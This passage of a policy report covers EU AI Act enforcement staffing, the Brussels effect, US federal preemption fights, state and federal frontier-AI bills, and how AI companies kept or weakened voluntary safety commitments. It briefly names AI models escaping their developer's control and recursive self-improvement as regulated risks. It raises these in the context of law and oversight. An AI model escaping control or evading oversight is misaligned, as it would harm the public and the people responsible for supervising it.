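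Whether the models in the two cases were already on the EU market may also matter. Stan reports that the July incident involved two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had Article 55 duties for it, and the argument about unreleased models would apply to only part of the incident. In Anthropic's case, much would depend on whether the model was already on the market when the tests took place.

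The outcome will affect how useful the code is. Its safety chapter focuses on a model's release, but the weeks of testing beforehand may be the most dangerous period. If a court decided that the Act does not cover that period, a signatory could follow the code closely and still run tests that endanger outsiders without breaking EU rules on models. Legislators would then have to close the gap, since the drafters of a code cannot extend the law.

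### Staff, and the problem of checking claims

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the whole AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan's figure of 36 is probably for the safety team at a slightly different date.

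Soares reports that the Commission had proposed 38 additional posts for the office, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented them as an expansion already under way, but Soares's account is more specific about the procedure and so more reliable. The Commission had separately advertised 40 contract positions in two of the office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, though some of these may overlap with the 38.

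The EU AI Office also had difficulty recruiting, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, although it had attracted some leading researchers to its safety unit. The Omnibus gave the office more AI systems to supervise. In the same law, the legislators called on the Commission to provide adequate staff and money, but only in a recital and subject to the normal budget procedure.

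About 38 safety specialists shared among eight large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, xAI and Meta) amount to fewer than five per company. Whether that is enough depends on their task, but it is probably enough to read reports and ask informed questions. Because staff are limited, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, argued for concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. She also expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

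Checking what companies report takes far more work. In November, three AI governance and safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter that Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

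Computing power, for example, is hard to verify because the provider calculates its own total. Suppose a company reports using 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model, just under the Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the AI Office asks again, it will receive the same figure. To check it, officials would need the data centre's records and someone who could tell which of the recorded work went into that model.

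If a company reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack, the AI Office can read how the company ran the test, but only a new test would show whether the result is accurate. A new test requires access to the same version of the model, staff or contractors who can design the test, and enough time to finish before the company replaces the model. Christoph warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and cited a recommendation by Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

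The office does have outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on their models. These channels may be the easiest way to check a declaration, because an engineer who worked on a model can say whether the company's account of its tests is accurate. But they depend on people coming forward and cannot replace an evaluation.

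So far, the Commission has sent questions that a small team can handle and has not announced any of the evaluations that would strain that team. A developer deciding whether to stay in the code will probably learn more from the first evaluation than from the next round of questions, because the evaluation will show whether officials can find something the company did not tell them.

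## How European rules and US law affect each other

EU rules can spread beyond Europe, a process that Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. For example, when a developer secures its model weights better to satisfy the AI Office, customers in every country benefit, because the company doesn't keep a separate European copy of the model. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so European rules could fill part of the gap. American states have also passed their own laws, and members of Congress have argued since the spring of 2025 over whether to override them.

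### The two forms of the Brussels effect

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, a company follows EU rules worldwide although only the EU requires it. In the de jure form, another government copies the rules into its own law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already pays to comply with EU rules has a reason to lobby for a similar law at home, so that its competitors there must pay too.

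Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto form:

1. The market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies would have nothing to change.
4. Companies cannot escape the rules by moving. An investment fund can relocate to another country, but a company that sells to Europeans cannot relocate its customers.
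5. One worldwide standard costs less than a separate version for Europe. Bradford calls this "non-divisibility".

### Which conditions hold for frontier models

Three of the conditions seem to hold. The EU is a large market, and OpenAI has named EU countries among its biggest markets. The code's safety chapter is more demanding than any frontier AI law now in force in the United States. Developers also cannot avoid the rules by moving abroad, because the AI Act covers every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

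The regulator's capacity is more doubtful, because the AI Office has strong powers but few safety specialists.

Non-divisibility depends on the duty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies would train a second one for Europe, but they can easily vary what happens after training:

| Duty or decision | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Securing the model's weights | Hardly, since customers everywhere use the same weights |
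| Obeying robots.txt when collecting training data | Only by training a separate model |
| Testing a model for systemic risks | Not the results, but it can release the model elsewhere before the tests end |
| Blocking certain requests | Yes, according to the user's location |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Yes |
| Choosing a release date | Yes |

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and needs three months for the assessment that the code requires before release in Europe. It could launch in the United States in March and in Europe in June. For those three months, American users would have a model that had not passed the European assessment, although they would probably benefit later if the assessment uncovered a fault.

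Companies have already delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users in July 2023, about two months after most other countries. In September 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Both cases predate the AI Act's duties for models, and the main obstacle was European privacy law, so they show that companies can treat Europe differently from the rest of the world but not that the code has led any to do so.

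A company that withholds a model from Europe loses sales there, and the loss grows with every month of delay, so a short delay is a more realistic threat than permanent withdrawal. When a company can limit a duty to its European business, the Brussels effect will depend mostly on whether other governments adopt similar rules.

### The EU code compared with two state laws

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, takes effect in January 2027.

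| | EU code's safety chapter and the AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to assess or reduce risks | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
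| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU covers more companies. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under either state law. The EU's penalties are also far higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. But California could impose penalties seven months before the Commission could fine anyone.

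The EU code also prescribes more of what a company must do, including hiring outside evaluators in most cases. SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risks and then follow that description. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition does not cover large-scale discrimination, which caused much argument in Europe.

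California's SB 53 is stricter about publication than the EU code because it requires developers to publish the framework itself, not just a summary. California law may therefore be the reason a researcher in Brussels can read what an American developer has promised.

### Where the similarities come from

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through safety frameworks that companies adopt and publish. The order of events suggests that this is not an example of the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments adopt laws like the EU's, although it could look like one.

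California's legislature had passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required safeguards and third-party audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, the day before drafting of the EU code began. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency law in July 2025, one day before the Commission published the final code. Wiener could have read the earlier European drafts, but he credited an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law.

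A shared origin explains the frameworks in the EU code and US state laws better than copying does. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the EU drafters began work. Those drafters openly started from such policies, and California's SB 53 made publishing them a legal duty. If the states had copied the EU code, their laws would probably include its more distinctive features, such as the four mandatory risks or deadlines that vary with the type of harm.

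In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not agree. SB 53 allows the state to accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, but has no similar provision for the EU code.

Copying is easier to trace inside the United States. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion reappear in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, and in a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would also have required a developer's framework to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The EU code could qualify, but the summary does not mention it.

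### The fight over federal preemption

Since 2025, lawmakers have made several attempts to override state AI laws through federal preemption, and Anthropic has proposed its own version:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | The House passed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
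| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | A similar override | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year override of laws on model development | The sponsors developed it into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override of state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | One sponsor produced a revised version in November |
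| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Override of some state AI laws | Anthropic pitched it to lawmakers |

The 2025 proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the effort to strike the first proposal. She later proposed a federal bill that, according to a summary from her office, would require large developers to manage catastrophic risk and would override state rules on the same subject. Her two positions are compatible if she objected to preemption without a federal replacement.

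Two bipartisan drafts from 2026 would have overridden some state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. The Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's page *US HB9925* (2026). Its official summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it aimed to preempt. States would have kept their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how businesses use AI.

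Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid fifty different sets of state rules. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards, and the office argued that the bill would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. That argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties already exclude small companies. The existing differences between the state laws also impose only a modest burden. A developer that files every incident report within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, except in an emergency. The case for uniform rules would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests.

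Opponents of preemption fear losing the only rules that exist. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who called preemption a "generational mistake" because states had acted while Congress stalled. In September, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They objected to Congress replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A strict federal law that preempted state laws could still protect the public better than a few modest ones, but it would prevent states from responding first to a new danger.

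Congress was slow to act on either view. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The executive order of December 2025

After Congress twice failed to preempt state AI laws, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and attach conditions to some federal broadband money. He also asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill.

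Birhane and colleagues describe the order as "banning state-level AI regulations", which overstates its effect. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, though a court can strike the law down or Congress can override it. The order could still discourage legislators from introducing bills if they feared a lawsuit or the loss of federal funds. That effect would be hard to detect, since bills that were never introduced would leave little record.

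It did not stop the states that mattered most for frontier AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois produced SB 315. In November 2026, a report Newsom had commissioned recommended giving California the authority to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, add that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. If California adopts them, its law will go well beyond the EU code in some respects.

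### Political spending in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent money on the candidates who would decide these questions. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but are barred from coordinating their spending with candidates.

Leading the Future, the best-known pro-industry group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. It wanted national rules instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026, mainly for state elections. These were separate from Leading the Future, although Birhane and colleagues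 attribute a single super PAC to Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped found the Public First network with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman. Public First Action opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections.

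These early commitments favoured the industry-friendly groups by about eight to one, but they are not totals for the election, and Public First Action was also seeking other donors. Despite their advantage, the industry-friendly groups had not obtained preemption by December. Voters' worries about AI helped the Democrats win Congress, and by then the leading bills had moved towards the position of the less well-funded groups.

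Trahan's change of position shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of money. Roll Call reported that in June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, her home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that states could go further. But the summer's safety incidents and the midterm elections came in between, and either could have persuaded her without the advertisements.

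### The three federal bills in December 2026

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
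|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Binding standards and testing before internal or public use |
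| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows in more detail how such a system could work. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have had to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have had to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then have suspended work on the model, initially for up to 45 days. Developers that defied the order would have faced penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

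The verification organisation would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a loose standard, because a very profitable or useful model could justify a large risk. The revenue test would also have let a new laboratory escape the framework and audit requirements if it had spent $2 billion on development but earned only $20 million. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

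The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its draft would let a federal testing body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said the proposal would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

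The SAFE AI Act would let US officials examine models before a company used them, even internally. This would address a problem that the EU has not solved, since it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during research. If Congress passed the bill, the EU might have reason to copy it when it next revised its own law. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

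None of the three will be easy to pass. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What developers told Brussels and Washington

| Company | Position on the EU code | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported mandatory safety frameworks and signed | Endorsed SB 53; later pitched a federal bill that would override some state laws |
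| OpenAI | Asked for simpler, more uniform rules and signed | Asked the White House for relief from state laws, and California to accept the EU code |
| Google | Objected to some copyright and testing measures but signed | Asked the White House to support preemption of state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act | Called SB 53 a positive step; financed industry-friendly candidates |

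OpenAI and Google have been fairly consistent, wanting uniform rules in Europe and a single national standard in the United States. Meta refused the EU code but welcomed California's SB 53, which, unlike the code, has no copyright chapter and does not require outside evaluation. A company could object to those parts of the code and still accept a duty to publish its own safety framework.

Anthropic's positions are harder to reconcile. It supported both the EU code and SB 53, and paid a group that opposed weak preemption. In October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been pitching privately. A company spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals it had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable,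 imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The European Commission can restrict a model without showing that such damage is imminent. A model that seemed likely to cause $400 million in damage through cyberattacks, without endangering anyone, could therefore be restricted under the AI Act but not blocked under Anthropic's draft.

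Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could forestall stronger rules. The draft's high threshold for blocking a model does not support that comparison, since the July FRONTIER Act used nearly the same figures and also required an imminent risk. The objection to preemption also applies to both bills. A developer that supports SB 53 and then asks Congress to override state laws may want one national rule, but it also gains protection from future California laws.

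The developers and their investors therefore disagree less about preemption itself than about what Congress should require in return. In its draft, Anthropic offered outside evaluations and a limited power to block models. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state laws in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government. That would have left them with fewer binding duties than Anthropic's draft.

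## What AI companies did with earlier voluntary commitments

When OpenAI proposed voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws in 2025, governments already had some experience with AI companies' promises. In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and the G7 governments had written a code of conduct for them. Most of the large American developers published what they had promised, but several other companies never did. By 2026, four leading developers had weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

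| Commitments | Companies | Main content | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and disclosure | No official body; researchers scored the companies in 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | No list of signatories; companies may file reports | 11 commitments on managing and reporting risks | The OECD publishes the companies' own reports |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework; do not release a model whose risks are intolerable | No official body; outside groups track publication |

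### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

1. test models internally and with outside experts by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming");
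2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what models can and cannot do;
7. do research on societal risks such as bias;
8. develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. It did not define how much testing or security would be enough, and it named nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

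Companies did not sign the G7 code in the same way, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire about seven areas of safety and governance, whose answers the OECD publishes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, also based in G7 countries, had not. The common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported.

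The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

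That promise could force a company to give up a product, which none of the White House promises was likely to do. Companies could still change their approach if they publicly explained why. They also promised to describe how outsiders helped check whether they followed their frameworks, but no one was assigned to check.

Companies had already given reason to doubt that they would keep such promises unprompted. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given this access.

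### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2025, researchers published the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on public evidence about their flagship models as of the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. One member of the team also helped write the EU code's transparency chapter, though the team said the two projects were unrelated.

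The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four indicators (13%).

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
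| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

For example, the White House commitment to protect model weights contained three requirements, and the researchers made each one an indicator. Companies promised to keep the weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and run a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee trying to steal the weights.

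| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programme to detect insider threats | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access limited to staff who need it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the tools restricted access to the weights. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started.

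Across all 16 companies, the researchers found evidence for 8 of the 48 possible points on weight security (17%). Their paper also gives a figure of 23%, which includes three points that Palantir received automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

Automatic points also raised the score for marking AI-generated content. A company whose main models produced no audio or images received all four points without doing anything. Nvidia, for instance, scored 50% overall but would have scored 42% if those four indicators had been left out. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, so this was the best-kept promise with or without the automatic points.

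The totals also depend on how the promises were divided into indicators, because public reporting counts for seven points and rewarding outside reports for only two. If the eight promises had counted equally, the average would have been 49%.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. A developer may have an excellent programme for detecting insider threats but not disclose it because the details could help a thief. The researchers accepted that full openness about security could be harmful, but noted that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. Other companies could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk.

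A point also does not prove that a company kept its promise well. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers had little choice but to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the White House had never specified what "protecting children" or "advancing privacy" required.

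The study also does not measure what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, but companies have reason to advertise that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of that group's lead reflects which companies the White House approached first and which were willing to sign.

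Measuring the effect of a promise would require scores from before and after it, for companies that signed and for similar ones that did not. If, to use invented figures, signatories rose from 30% to 53% while other developers rose from 20% to 38%, the promise might account for only about five of the signatories' 23 points, because the others gained 18 without signing. Nobody collected such scores in 2023, and most of the prominent American developers had signed, which leaves few companies to compare them with.

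### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which records the position shortly after the February 2025 deadline, divides the 20 signatories as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
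| Published a draft | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. The others made little progress. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had still not kept the promise by that November, among them all three Chinese companies. These were probably the same eight that had published nothing or something narrower in February. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral AI or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

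The Seoul text set no formal consequences for missing the deadline. Mistral AI later signed the EU code. Its failure to publish a framework clearly broke its Seoul promise, but does not show that it has broken the EU code, because the code does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full.

It is hard to hold AI companies to the safety frameworks they have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

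Outside audits could help check whether companies keep their commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Without them, the public has to rely on what companies report about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic and Meta said most of the measures in their frameworks were fully in operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still putting theirs into practice. The institute could not verify these answers.

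### The promise to stop

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to stop in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

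Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons:

- Competition had increased, and the AI sector still lacked effective regulation, according to a statement that Firstpost reports.
- The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for.
- If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this argument from the company's announcement.

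The third reason is the most serious, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But it is convincing only if the company that pauses really is more careful than its rivals, and if its example would not persuade them or their governments to act. Every developer is inclined to believe that it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to stop.

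Anthropic offered more disclosure in return, and presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a dangerous model than before, but they have less assurance that the company will hold it back, since Anthropic could still pause but no longer promises to.

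Other developers also weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute is not neutral, since one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. However, these findings are about published texts, so anyone can check them by comparing the old and new versions.

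At least two of the frameworks that companies released around the February 2025 deadline already contained exceptions like these, so part of what looks like a later retreat reflects commitments that were weak from the start.

Whether the companies broke their Seoul commitments depends on which passage one applies. The text allowed approaches to "evolve" if companies gave their reasons publicly, and Anthropic gave its reasons. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for competition, so a framework that lets a company go ahead because its rivals are doing so is hard to reconcile with it. The companies have weakened that promise but have not yet clearly acted against it, since none is known to have released a model that it had itself judged to be over the threshold for intolerable risk.

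Frequent revision also makes a voluntary policy harder to enforce, even informally. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A critic who wants to hold the company to its policy must first establish which version applied when it made a given decision.

Laws are harder to revise than voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic also had a separate compliance framework, which sets out how it detects and reports incidents under the AI Act and California's SB 53. Anthropic can rewrite that framework, but it cannot remove the legal duties behind it. The reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its promise are also reasons for binding rules, because a law that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development.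 According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide.

### Do signatories of the EU code publish more?

No published study appears to have measured whether signatories of the EU code have released more safety documents than non-signatories since August 2025. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

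| Company | EU code | Safety framework | G7 report | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Filed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Filed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Filed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | Published | None | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No public position | None | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | None | None | 0.87 |
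| xAI | Safety chapter only | Published | None | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | None | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Signed | None | None | 0.33 |

The three highest-scoring companies all signed the code, but so did the lowest-scoring. Meta, which refused, published a framework and scored well above xAI and Mistral AI. Meta has also risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, in the winter of 2025, while xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, has fallen from fourth to seventh.

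These figures are weak evidence of the code's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks more than a year before there was a code to sign, so their lead cannot be due to signing it. The index also covers much more than published documents, including military work and performance on safety tests, and it leaves out Amazon and Microsoft.

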